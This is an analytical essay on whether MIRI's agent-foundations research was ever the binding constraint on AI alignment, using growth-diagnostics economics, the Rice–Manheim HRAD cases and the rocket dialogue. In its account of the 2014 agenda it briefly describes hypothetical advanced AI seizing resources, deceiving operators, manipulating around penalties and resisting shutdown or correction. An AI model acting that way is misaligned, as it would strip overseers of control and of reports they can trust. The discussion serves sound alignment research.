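# Whether agent-foundations problems were ever the binding constraint on AI alignment

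## What agent foundations studied, and why the question arises

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organisations to work on it. From 2013 on, MIRI gave priority to what is now called agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoning and choice by agents that are part of the world they reason about. The work was mathematical and seemed far removed from any AI program running at the time. Typical questions were how to assign a probability to a theorem nobody has proved yet, and what a computer program should choose when it knows that an exact copy of itself faces the same choice.

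People disagree about whether such problems ever set the limit on progress in alignment, and the disagreement is partly about what MIRI's researchers thought the problems were for. The researchers' fullest early statement is a technical agenda that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both then at MIRI, wrote in 2014.

### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released an overview of its technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, on 23 December 2014 with a blog post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Six supporting papers covered the individual topics in more detail. MIRI retitled the overview in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, and Springer published it under the new title as a book chapter in 2017.

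*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from the premise that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. It argues that, unless its designers took special care, a system far more capable than people would therefore have reasons to seize resources that people use, deceive its operators and resist correction. The paper calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This definition is narrower than the one above because it excludes weaker systems and requires the goals to be good as well as intended.

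The agenda has three parts. The largest, highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), concerns how to build an agent that will dependably pursue whatever goals it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined. The motivating example is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that when a system can find strategies its makers have not thought of, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and that designers also need a formal account of why they expect it to behave well there.

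The next part of the agenda, error tolerance, concerns how to keep an agent open to correction when its early versions are bound to contain mistakes. The shutdown problem is a small test case. The task is to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without making it want to press the button itself or stop anyone else from pressing it. Simply penalising deception does not look promising, because a capable agent would search for forms of manipulation that the penalty does not cover.

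The remaining part, value specification, concerns where the goals come from. Nobody can write out human intentions in full, so a system would have to learn them, much as an image classifier learns to recognise cats. But it could learn the wrong goals. If it were trained on many pictures of happy people labelled "good", the simplest generalisation might be that people value human-shaped things that mimic happiness, and the system might then build animatronic figures. Intelligence alone does not solve this, because an agent can understand a goal without adopting it, just as people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

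Four of the agenda's six research topics belong to HRAD. Soares and Fallenstein say they gave it more topics because it had produced the most questions they could make progress on at the time.

### Four problems about reliable agents

Textbook theories of ideal reasoning and choice assume that the agent is outside its world and has unlimited time to think. A real agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same stuff, and has to act before it has finished calculating. Each of the four topics concerns a way the textbook theories fail because of these differences.

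Realistic world-models are models of a world that contains the agent doing the modelling. The classic idealisation is an induction problem that Ray Solomonoff set out in 1964. A predictor receives one bit at a time from an environment that could be any computer program, and tries to predict the next bit. It gives more weight to shorter programs (in the standard version, a program of n bits has weight 2^−n). Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards, and his ideal agent, AIXI, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In both cases the agent and environment are separate and interact only through a channel. An agent inside its world has to consider only those possible worlds in which it exists, and nobody had worked out formally which worlds those are, or what should count as a simple one. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of naturalised induction.

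Specifying an agent's goal is also difficult. AIXI's rewards are part of what it observes, so a very capable agent like it would get the most reward by taking control of its own observation channel. To score an agent on the state of the world instead, designers need a way to find the goal's terms in the agent's model. Suppose the goal is to produce diamond, which the designers define by its atomic structure, but the agent models the world using quantum physics. The designers then have to identify what in that model corresponds to diamond. The agenda's name for this problem is ontology identification.

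A decision theory is a rule that picks out which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. The usual rule is to compute an expected utility for each available action a,

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome, if the agent did a) × U(outcome),

and to take the action with the highest total. The rule presupposes that "if the agent did a" has a clear meaning. For a deterministic program in a deterministic world there is exactly one action the program will take, so every other line of the calculation describes something that cannot happen. The prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. Two players each cooperate or defect; each gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both fare better if both cooperate than if both defect. Now let the second player be an exact copy of the first. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying one's own, and so recommends defection,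 although the two moves cannot differ. A better rule would let the copy's move vary as well, but it would then need an account of what counts as a copy. Does the same algorithm in another programming language count? What about a program that behaves the same way only 98% of the time? Soares and Fallenstein allow that causal reasoning, with its faults, may be good enough for building a smarter-than-human system. Their worry is that such a system could choose badly in systematic ways even if its goals were good.

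Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, because working it out takes too long. The agenda's example is a box with a complicated contraption inside. A ball goes in and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can represent doubt about which contraption is in the box. Once the reasoner knows the exact design, however, the theory allows no doubt about where the ball will come out, because it assumes that anyone who knows a set of facts knows all their consequences. If statement A implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A, however long the proof. A real reasoner may know the design and still have no idea where the ball will come out, so it needs probabilities for claims that logic has already settled, and a method for revising them as it calculates.

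Logical uncertainty also underlies the other topics. An agent that models a world that contains it, or considers what another copy of its program would do, cannot calculate everything in advance. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of logical uncertainty seemed necessary both for stating the problem of naturalised induction and for making sense of "if the agent did a". They found none of the existing proposals fully satisfactory. One prior (a starting set of probabilities over logical sentences) had desirable properties, but other researchers had proved that no computable procedure could approximate it.

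Vingean reflection is reasoning reliably about an agent more capable than oneself, such as a successor, without simulating it. It is named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict smarter minds. Backwards induction, the textbook way to plan around another agent, means computing what that agent would do in each situation and reasoning back from there. An agent that could do this for its successor would already know all the successor's moves, and the successor would not be any smarter. The agent must therefore trust its successor on general grounds, most naturally that the two reason in the same way and that this reasoning is sound. That step fails in formal logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot certify a successor that relies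 on the same one. The agenda calls this the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein gave Vingean reflection its own section because they expected people to reach superintelligence indirectly, by building a system that then improves itself, in which case the outcome depends on that system's judgement of its own modifications.

### The reasons for choosing them

In a section titled "Why These Problems?", Soares and Fallenstein apply four tests to research topics. A topic should be tractable, with concrete questions to work on even though nobody then had a design for a smarter-than-human system to examine. It should be uncrowded, so they leave out program verification, which they consider crucial but which already had an active research community. It should be focused, meaning more useful for making systems aligned than for making them intelligent. Finally, it should be a problem that people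 cannot safely hand over to an AI.

The last test needs some explanation, since one might hope that early AI systems would do most of the remaining research. Soares and Fallenstein share part of that hope. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own eyesight began poor, and most agents would want better eyesight anyway. But an agent with reasons to deceive its programmers has no similar interest in removing those reasons. A separate argument for leaving theory to humans is that a problem is much harder to delegate when people don't yet understand what they are asking for. People could ask a machine for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning because they know what ideal Bayesian reasoning is. Before probability theory, they would have had much more trouble asking for good ways to revise their confidence.

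*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the earlier version of the agenda, considers building a system whose decisions are good enough, confining it to areas where people trust it, and letting it work out a better decision theory. The paper argues that knowledge at the time was too limited even for this indirect approach.

Their topics have the most trouble passing the test of focus, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge in the discussion section. Some readers thought that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory and expected more on constraining an AI or teaching it values. Soares and Fallenstein grant that progress on these topics might help people build intelligent systems of every kind, but they maintain that it would help alignment more, and they support this with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued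 that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible continuations and works backwards from the endings. No computer can build the full tree, but anyone who understands the idea knows what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate and can judge whether it is a good one. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence the same kind of theoretical basis.

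Readers attacked the analogy as soon as it appeared. *MIRI's technical research agenda* (Soares, 2014), the post that presented the document on the forum LessWrong, drew the objection that bridges and aircraft came out of theory and experiment together, because knowing the basic laws had not been enough to predict how materials and air flow would behave. Another objection was that the human mind is generally intelligent without an algorithm for naturalised induction, a rigorous grasp of counterfactuals or an explicit set of logical priors. Soares agreed that practical work was indispensable and that people could probably reach general intelligence by piling up heuristics. But he feared that if they did so before they could answer the theoretical questions, they would be much more likely to end up with an AI hostile to human interests. The example of the human mind therefore bears on whether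 one can build an intelligent system without the theory, which Soares did not deny. It does little to settle whether one can align such a system without the theory, which neither side could check in 2014 because no such system was available to them.

### Needed, or only helpful

Soares and Fallenstein's text can be read as claiming either that nobody could build a safe advanced AI without this research or only that the research would help. From the introduction to the discussion, they repeat that work done now will "make it easier" to develop aligned systems later. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page that presents the agenda and its supporting papers, makes only this weaker claim, and more cautiously, saying that the research "could make it easier". But Soares and Fallenstein also write of "theoretical prerequisites" for aligned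 systems, beyond what misaligned ones require. They hold that where mistakes can kill people it is "crucial that certain theoretical insights come first", and they think it unlikely that anyone could align a superintelligence built from poorly understood heuristics.

Most of the wording changes between versions made the claims more cautious. The introduction MIRI first posted calls a solid theoretical understanding of why one may be confident in a system "necessary", while both full versions call it "important". The earlier version says "the theory" must come first, and the later one asks for certain insights. The later version also says the results it describes would make alignment "markedly easier" rather than "drastically easier". But Soares and Fallenstein, who had at first written only that research would make aligned systems easier to design, added the stronger sentence about prerequisites,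 so the revisions do not amount to a retreat from the stronger claim.

The two claims are compatible if one distinguishes a finished theory from a sufficient understanding. Soares and Fallenstein state that people need not solve every part of the problem in advance, because trustworthy early systems could take over some of the work. In the earlier version, they add that fully satisfactory theories of logical uncertainty and decision theory may be out of reach, but that people would still need to understand the obstacles well enough to justify high confidence in a system they delegate to. They therefore treat knowing why one is entitled to trust a system as essential, but not any particular theorem about logical priors. People need this understanding for justified confidence rather than for safety itself, since a system that nobody understood might turn out to be safe by luck.

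Soares made a stronger claim in conversation, telling one of his critics that he expected that resolving these confusions "will be necessary to create reliable AGI systems", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. By 2016 the institute had returned to a weaker claim. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) says that alignment "will be a much more difficult task" without a basic formal theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making, which falls short of calling the theory a prerequisite.

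### From the agenda to the list of 2022

Five documents mark out the period:

- December 2014: Soares and Fallenstein's agenda.
- July 2016: a second MIRI agenda, on systems that descend from present machine learning, to which MIRI assigned about half of its research time.
- 2018: "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, defends the older work.
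- November 2018: a research update in which MIRI (2018) describes the purpose of that work as the removal of confusion.
- 5 June 2022: a long list of reasons to expect disaster, by Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*.

MIRI worked on the HRAD topics for years and thought it was making progress. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rates the institute's progress in each year from 2015 to 2017 on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction together scored 5, 5 and 2. Decision theory scored 3 every year, and Vingean reflection scored 3, 4 and 4. Error tolerance scored 1, 1 and 2, and value specification 1, 2 and 1. The ratings are MIRI researchers' own judgements of how important each year's best results were, not of how much time they spent. By these ratings, almost all of MIRI's successes were in the part of the agenda that critics found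 hardest to connect with alignment.

The central problems of the agent-foundations agenda are largely missing from the headline items of Yudkowsky's 2022 list of "reasons why AGI will kill you". Logical uncertainty, where MIRI had rated its own work most highly, is not among them. According to *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a separate essay that offers a simpler case, the list emphasizes "specific open technical problems", so a preference for broad themes cannot explain the omission. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* adds that the difficulty Yudkowsky calls lethal is not that of perfect or provable alignment, the standard by which a theory of ideal reasoning might look most urgent.

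MIRI's researchers may have studied the earlier problems to understand alignment, in which case the problems would not necessarily belong in a list of dangers. Or they may have thought that nobody could build a safe advanced AI without solving these problems. In that case, the problems' absence in 2022 needs an explanation, such as a change of mind or a change in what seemed achievable in time. It is also possible that work on the problems gave little insight into alignment and removed no obstacle to it.

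## What it would mean for a problem to be the binding constraint

In optimisation, a constraint binds if it limits the result and is slack if it does not. If a bakery's only oven runs day and night while sacks of flour pile up in the storeroom, a second oven would let it bake more bread, but another sack of flour would not, even though bread requires flour. A constraint's shadow price is the amount by which the best achievable result would improve if the constraint were loosened by one small unit. Here the oven is the binding constraint, with a positive shadow price, and the flour's shadow price is zero.

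In alignment, the result to improve is the chance of success, and the constraints are whatever people lack, such as ideas, training methods, skilled researchers or time. An unsolved problem is a binding constraint if progress on it would raise that chance. Several problems may bind at once, in which case "the binding constraint" is the one where a small amount of progress would raise the chance most.

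*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applied this idea to poor countries whose governments cannot carry out every reform at once. In its model, each of an economy's many distortions, such as taxes and market failures, acts as a constraint with its own multiplier, λ. Side effects aside, a small reduction in a distortion raises welfare in proportion to its λ, which is zero once the constraint stops binding. The biggest distortion need not have the biggest λ. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would hardly affect growth in a country where firms have little wish to invest.

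Binding is easily confused with other properties. A problem is a prerequisite if nobody can build a safe advanced AI without solving it. Flour is a prerequisite for bread, but it is not the binding constraint for a bakery that has plenty of it. The Growth Lab, the Harvard group that applies Hausmann's method, describes its task as finding which of the many things that growth needs is holding progress back the most. A solution is sufficient if it would secure success by itself. A second oven is not sufficient, because a bakery also needs flour. A problem is hard if solving it would take a lot of work, which is separate from its shadow price, the value of a solution. A problem is neglected if few people work on it. Soares and Fallenstein preferred uncrowded topics, and there are good reasons to, but a topic can also be uncrowded because it matters little.

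### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that success in alignment depends on three inputs, each scored from 0 to 1. Theory scores 0.6, training methods 0.3 and time 0.5. The value of a theoretical advance depends on how these inputs combine.

If success equals the lowest score among the inputs, it is 0.3, the score for training methods, and raising theory from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing. Theory is still a prerequisite, because a score of zero would mean no success, but it would become the binding constraint only after training methods and time had both reached 0.6.

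If the inputs multiply, theory at 0.6, training methods at 0.3 and time at 0.5 give a success level of 0.09. Every input now binds to some degree. But an increase of 0.3 lifts success to 0.135 if it goes to theory, 0.144 if it goes to time and 0.18 if it goes to training methods, so theory has the lowest marginal value of the three.

Now suppose that another method does theory's job in half the cases where theory fails. The job then has a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and success starts at 0.12. Raising theory to 0.9 brings success to 0.1425. The gain is 0.0225, half of what it was without the substitute. Theory is also no longer a prerequisite, because success would be 0.075 with no theory at all.

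| How the inputs combine | Success at the start | With theory at 0.9 | With training methods at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest decides | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| They multiply | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.18 |
| They multiply, and theory has a partial substitute | 0.12 | 0.1425 | 0.24 |

A problem can therefore be a prerequisite without being the binding constraint, as theory is in the first row, or the reverse, as in the last row. Even a proof that alignment requires a theory of logical uncertainty would not show that the lack of one was what held the field back.

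The example also ignores that equal steps can take unequal effort. If a year's work could raise theory by 0.3 but training methods by only 0.05, theory would be the better use of the year under multiplication (0.135 against 0.105), despite its lower shadow price. MIRI chose its topics partly because it could make progress on them, and that might have been right even if something else was the tighter limit.

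Side effects can reverse the result. If the theoretical advance also helped people build advanced AI sooner, lowering the score for time from 0.5 to 0.3, success would drop from 0.09 to 0.081. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reports that Wei Dai gave a worry of this kind as a reason for stopping his work on decision theory.

### Goal, method and date

So far "success" has meant a single goal, but people in alignment have different goals. Some hope for a pivotal act, a limited task done with powerful AI that would stop others from later building a catastrophic one. Others want an AI that holds human values perfectly and can be left to act on them indefinitely. A developer who needs one bounded task done might manage with a partial understanding of the system and close supervision. A system that is handed the future and will rewrite itself many times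 needs to reason far better about its successors, so Vingean reflection could be a binding constraint on the second goal but not the first.

Issa Rice's forum post *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020) sorts the arguments for MIRI's agenda. In a comment on it, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy ranks goals by the strength of the guarantee they offer. Her Plan A is to produce a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and either a proof that the algorithm is aligned or evidence as solid as that behind modern cryptography. Plan B is to prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and argue informally that a practical one is just as aligned. Kosoy compares these two algorithms to Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method that provably converges on the right answer, and deep Q-learning, its practical relative, which has no such known guarantee. Plan C requires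 only enough theory to model every possible failure rigorously and argue informally that the algorithm avoids them all.

Kosoy thinks a sane civilisation would wait for Plan A, but in ours she would take the best plan that is ready when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. On this view, the amount of theory that success requires depends on how much time there is, because people with less time have to accept a weaker guarantee, which needs less theory.

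Which problems are binding also depends on how people build AI. A reader's comment on *Plausible cases for HRAD work* frames this as an optimisation problem. R1 is all the research that mainstream AI researchers will have finished by the time they create AGI, and R2 is the smallest amount of further successful research that would make an aligned AGI possible. The useful question is which of the problems people can already work on are likely to be in R2. If the mainstream built AI out of explicit rules of reasoning, much of the theory of reasoning might already be in R1. If it trains large networks whose workings nobody understands, R1 contains little of that theory, and R2 might contain either the theory or ways of inspecting and shaping networks.

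Since nobody can be sure which of these situations will arise, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, recommends working on "robust bottlenecks", which *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* defines as obstacles under many different assumptions. His *The Plan* (2023) describes one possible route to alignment that uses existing kinds of AI. People first clear up their confusions about agency and abstraction well enough to interpret trained systems reliably, then look among a system's internal concepts for a good target to aim it at. So a researcher can accept that AI will come from training and still regard confusion about agency as an obstacle. But agency and abstraction are broad subjects, and Wentworth's plan does not imply that the particular problems of 2014 are the ones to solve.

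The date when advanced AI arrives matters because adding people doesn't speed up some kinds of work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a theory takes twenty years because each step depends on the one before, that suitable training methods take five years, and that advanced AI is twenty-two years away. Work on the theory can wait two years at most, while work on training methods can wait seventeen. Anyone who puts off the theory until the lack of it causes problems will start too late. If advanced AI is only ten years away, nobody can finish the theory in time, and another year of work on it is useful only if a partial theory is useful.

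The same problem could therefore have been the right one to start on in 2014 and a poor choice in 2022, even if what alignment requires did not change. MIRI has since moved away from agent foundations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes its reason, which was growing pessimism about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". That reason concerns whether the work could be finished in time, so the work may still have been a prerequisite for alignment.

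AI systems that do research could relax this limit if the work can be split among many of them. The research organisation Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers three cases for technological growth once AI automates research and development: limits on parallel work might not bind, might slow explosive growth, or might prevent it. Epoch AI adds that automation could speed up research by making each AI researcher more intelligent, which would help even with steps that must be done in sequence.

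### Four cases for HRAD

Rice wrote the 2020 post because people debating the value of HRAD work did not agree on what they were debating. Rice later turned it into the 2022 paper with David Manheim. They find four arguments for the work, which they call cases.

The incidental utility case for HRAD is that the research does some good. Dai, for instance, argued that work on decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail. This case is the easiest to defend, but it gives no reason to put HRAD ahead of other research.

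The case for deconfusion is that people who are less confused about minds and agency will be better able to predict, detect and fix safety problems, even if they never arrive at an exact theory.

According to the precise specification case, the research can produce a theory of rationality exact enough for people to build an advanced agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. MIRI researcher Abram Demski has written that he expects people to be able to do this eventually, though he did not necessarily claim to be working towards it.

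The prediction case is for developing a theory that people could apply to any agent, including one produced by opaque machine learning, to predict roughly what it will do. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made this case, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. Wentworth did say he was working towards such a theory.

Rice and Manheim express the difference between the last two cases, which they credit to Demski, in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the advanced AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one system:

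∃x P(x) ("there exists an x such that P(x)").

Prediction requires a theory that makes it true of every system:

∀x P(x) ("for all x, P(x)").

A theory of one well-understood design makes the world safer only if developers adopt that design. If they train something else, only a "for all" theory, which covers any design, applies to it directly, and such a theory is much harder to get. Kosoy thinks it is too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary computer code is almost always intractable, and Kosoy would at least restrict how the agent is designed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that anyone could have such a theory in the critical period when AGI is new.

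The paper condenses the whole argument into one Boolean expression, a formula built from statements that are each true or false. HRAD is a promising agenda if

S and (not M) and (I or (F and U) or R),

where

- S: AI safety matters;
- M: research on making machine-learning systems safe is promising;
- I: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI;
- F: people can find a precise theory of rationality;
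- U: people can use that precise theory to help align AGI;
- R: people can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of arbitrary agents.

Rice defines a precise theory as one that still works at two or more removes from its subject (as when a theory of rationality informs machine learning, which in turn produces AGI), and an imprecise theory as one that works at one remove at most. Manheim objected in a comment on the 2020 post that every extra layer makes the result less accurate, and that the advantage of a precise theory is that people can calculate how much accuracy they lose.

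The formula shows where two people disagree. Someone who accepts S and I but rejects M already has a complete case for HRAD and can ignore the dispute about precise theories. Someone who rejects I has more to settle. But the formula treats machine-learning safety only as a rival to HRAD. If M is true, HRAD fails to qualify, even though alignment might need both kinds of research, as it does in the invented example when the inputs multiply. The formula also doesn't require that a predictive theory be useful once found, although Rice and Manheim mention elsewhere in the paper that a critic could deny that it would be.

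Three of the cases (all except incidental utility) also include the claim that people cannot align smarter-than-human AI without HRAD research. This claim is necessary because Rice wanted to explain why someone would regard HRAD as the overwhelming priority and expect disaster if people neglected it, and showing only that the research helps would not explain that. The argument for the claim is that people who do not deeply understand how their systems reason will probably get alignment wrong. Other ways of gaining that understanding, such as iterated amplification (a proposal to train AI on hard tasks by breaking them into easier ones), supposedly do not break the thinking down far enough.

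The 2020 post says only that people are "likely" to fail without the research, whereas the 2022 paper says that there is no hope. The 2022 claim rules out a system that is safe by luck, and it is stronger than it needs to be to show that the research should take priority. The reader who proposed R1 and R2 points out that HRAD could be one of several prerequisites and still be the most urgent research, for instance because other researchers neglect it or because it lies on the critical path.

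The cases also show how research meant to produce understanding could still be a prerequisite. Demski treated it as both in a 2018 remark that Rice and Manheim quote. He did not think there was one true decision theory to discover, and he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused. But he also thought that AI safety work "seems fairly hopeless" while people remain so confused about agency. For Demski, as for Soares and Fallenstein, the prerequisite is therefore enough understanding, not a finished solution to any named problem.

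### What would count as evidence

If MIRI's researchers meant the problems as a way to understand alignment, we should find that they said so when they chose them. We should also find that they valued partial results that cleared up a confusion, and did not need every theorem to be used in a working AI. Whether they gained any understanding is a separate question, and the best sign that they did would be that people working on quite different approaches to alignment adopted their concepts.

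If people who called agent-foundations problems the binding constraint meant that they were prerequisites, one would expect them to say that nobody could build a safe advanced AI without the solutions. A plan in which a later step used a solution would be better evidence that they meant this, because it would show what the solution was needed for. Proving the claim would require an argument that covers every plausible way of building an aligned AI. It would be false if someone built an aligned system more capable than its makers without the solutions. Success with less capable systems is weaker evidence against it, because the claim was always about more capable ones.

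The remaining possibility is that the work was neither. This is more plausible if people made progress in alignment without the concepts and lost nothing by it. MIRI's departure from the field supports this reading only if its researchers left because the problems had proved irrelevant. If they left for lack of time, their departure fits the other readings equally well.

None of this settles whether the problems were binding, which needs evidence of its own. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists four signs that economists use, and each has a rough counterpart in alignment:

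- The constraint has a high shadow price. Alignment theory has no market price, so the nearest substitute is informed opinion about how much another theorist would add, compared with another experimenter.
- When the constraint loosens, the result improves. MIRI thought most highly of its results on logical uncertainty, so one can ask whether aligning an AI became any easier after them.
- People try to get round the constraint. Developers would look for ways to justify confidence in a system without a theory of how it reasons.
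- Those who depend least on the scarce input do best. Approaches to alignment that need little theory would get further than those that need a lot.

In alignment the last two signs are weak evidence, because they would also appear if nobody had ever needed the theory. Lippolis explains the underlying logic with Bayes' rule:

P(binding | sign) = P(sign | binding) × P(binding) / P(sign).

A sign is weak evidence that a constraint binds if it appears almost as often when the constraint does not bind. Economists can compare many countries to learn how common a sign is, and they can measure the result with growth rates, but alignment has a single history and no agreed measure of success. The second sign is therefore the most informative of the four, provided one can name something that people could do with an AI system only after a theoretical result.

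Lippolis also reports the criticism that the economists' method concentrates on short-term growth and ignores constraints that will bind later. A theory that takes twenty years to develop would show few of these signs in its first years, even if everything eventually depended on it. The evidence about the early work therefore has to include how much time MIRI's researchers thought they had and what they expected the theory to do at the end of that time.

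## Understanding as the aim: deconfusion and the rocket dialogue

MIRI's best-known account of what its theory was for is "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky. It is set in a world where people build aircraft but have never discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer. Alfonso, a sceptical visitor, cannot see what her mathematics has to do with flying to the Moon.

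Soares used the comparison as early as 31 December 2015, in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, a blog post that began as an attempt to turn an early draft of the dialogue into an essay. MIRI's agenda was then a year old, so Yudkowsky and Soares did not invent this defence after years of disappointing results.

### Beth's argument

Newspapers in Beth's world worry that evil spirits will take over spaceplanes. Beth worries that nobody knows how to aim one. Her case has six steps:

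1. Nobody can describe a path that would take even a simplified rocket from the Earth to the Moon.
2. Pointing the nose at the Moon and steering along the way will not get a rocket there. Calculations that ignore the atmosphere already suggest this, and the complications they leave out do not make the trip easier.
3. If nobody can explain rigorously why a plan should work in principle, it has almost no chance of working in practice.
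4. People lack basic concepts, and not just one or two parts for a design that nearly works.
5. The way to gain those concepts is to solve simple, exactly stated problems that anyone able to reach the Moon would find easy.
6. This will probably take more total time than any other problem in rocket safety.

She concludes that a better understanding of trajectories is the most important thing to work on next.

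Most parts of the story have a counterpart in AI. The names of Beth's two mathematical problems are puns on the names of their counterparts, and the other counterparts are easy to infer.

| In the story | In AI |
|---|---|
| Evil spirits in spaceplanes | AI that turns malevolent, as in news stories |
| Fins that keep a plane stable in wind | Safety work on present systems |
| Putting an ideal cannonball into orbit ("tiling positions") | Tiling agents, which build successors they can trust |
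| Adding up tiny vectors ("logical undiscreteness") | Logical uncertainty |
| A detailed map of the Moon | A detailed account of human values |
| Keeping the Moon in view and steering | Correcting an AI as problems appear |

The tiling positions problem is to find the speed and angle at which to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but thinks her institute might learn something fundamental from a solution.

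Anyone who knows Newton's mechanics can see what she is missing. A ball moving at speed v in a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. Gravity supplies an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the Earth's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Setting the two equal gives

v = √(GM/r).

Just above the ground, the orbital speed v is about 7.9 kilometres per second. At the Moon's distance, the same formula gives about 1 kilometre per second, which matches the Moon's actual speed. Someone who solves the cannon puzzle has therefore learned why the Moon stays up, and can start to calculate how a rocket might meet it.

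Adding tiny vectors is a way to get from a rocket's changing acceleration to its path. One divides the flight into short intervals of length Δt and adds up the small changes:

v(T) ≈ v(0) + Σ a(tᵢ)Δt, and x(T) ≈ x(0) + Σ v(tᵢ)Δt,

where a is acceleration, v velocity and x position. As the intervals shrink, the sums approach exact values, and this is integral calculus. Alfonso imagines a crew at their viewports complaining that they lack vectors tiny enough to correct their course. Beth's difficulty is more basic, since her mathematics can describe only rockets that move in straight lines.

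Soares explains the parallel in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. MIRI's researchers studied logical uncertainty because the existing theory of rational agents does not allow for it, and so does not describe any AI that anyone could build, not because they foresaw an AI that would cause a catastrophe by mishandling it.

The analogy fits tiling agents less closely. A Moon rocket never needs to return to its starting point, so the cannonball is only an exercise. But an AI that improves itself would need successors it could trust, so work on tiling agents is closer to a practical need than the dialogue suggests.

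Beth tells Alfonso three times that he is drawing "much too straight" or much too direct a line from the mathematics to future rockets. She uses cannons because people have had exact mathematics for them since the sixteenth century. She cannot even prove that a realistic rocket won't fly around the Earth in a square. She also admits that she might learn nothing from the cannonball, because it is hard to know in advance which questions are important.

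She takes it seriously anyway because anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon could easily put the cannonball into orbit. Since nobody can put the cannonball into orbit, she infers that nobody can land on the Moon. The inference is valid, but it treats the unsolved puzzle as a sign of ignorance, and solving the puzzle might not remove the underlying ignorance. Its first premise may also be false in AI. If developers could align a system by training it well, without being able to say how an ideal reasoner treats unproved theorems, then their failure to solve logical uncertainty would not show that they cannot align anything.

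After the dialogue appeared, some LessWrong readers who had followed MIRI closely said they understood for the first time that MIRI studied decision theory and tiling agents because these topics exposed confusions. They had thought the problems were failures MIRI expected to see in future systems.

### Near-zero odds and the claim of urgency

Alfonso suspects Beth's institute of wanting mathematical certainty about rockets that have to fly through weather. Beth replies that no theorem can provide certainty about a physical object. She is trying to raise the chance of success above "approximately 0%", where she thinks it stands, not from 99% to 100%. She argues that if she could prove a rocket would reach the Moon through a perfect vacuum, engineers might add steering jets and get there in reality. Yudkowsky's statement in 2022 that he was not asking for provable alignment was therefore consistent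 with his position in 2018.

Beth also wants exactness because it lets people settle arguments. One engineer can say what an exact design will do in a given situation and another can show that it will do something else, whereas the inventor of a vague design can answer every objection by saying that the rocket won't do that.

Near the end, Beth gives rough odds. If a plan sounds plausible and nobody has convincingly explained how it would fail, she gives it about a 0% chance. If it seems so well understood that it should definitely work in good conditions, she might go as high as 85%. Much of the argument depends on this gap, and Beth supports it mainly by saying how hard rocketry is. Near-zero odds are plausible for tasks with a small target and no partial success, such as sending a rocket to the Moon. They are less convincing for something like a steam engine, because even a bad one does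 some work, and engineers built useful ones long before anyone worked out thermodynamics. People who think that alignment allows partial success have no reason to accept the near-zero figure.

Beth's claim about the binding constraint is in her remark about time. The problem that takes longest to solve has the earliest deadline for starting. But this makes it the most urgent only if rockets cannot succeed without a solution, adding people later would not shorten the work much, and there is still time to finish. People can drop a long project that is merely helpful. So when Beth infers urgency from length, she is treating the theory of aiming as a prerequisite that determines the schedule.

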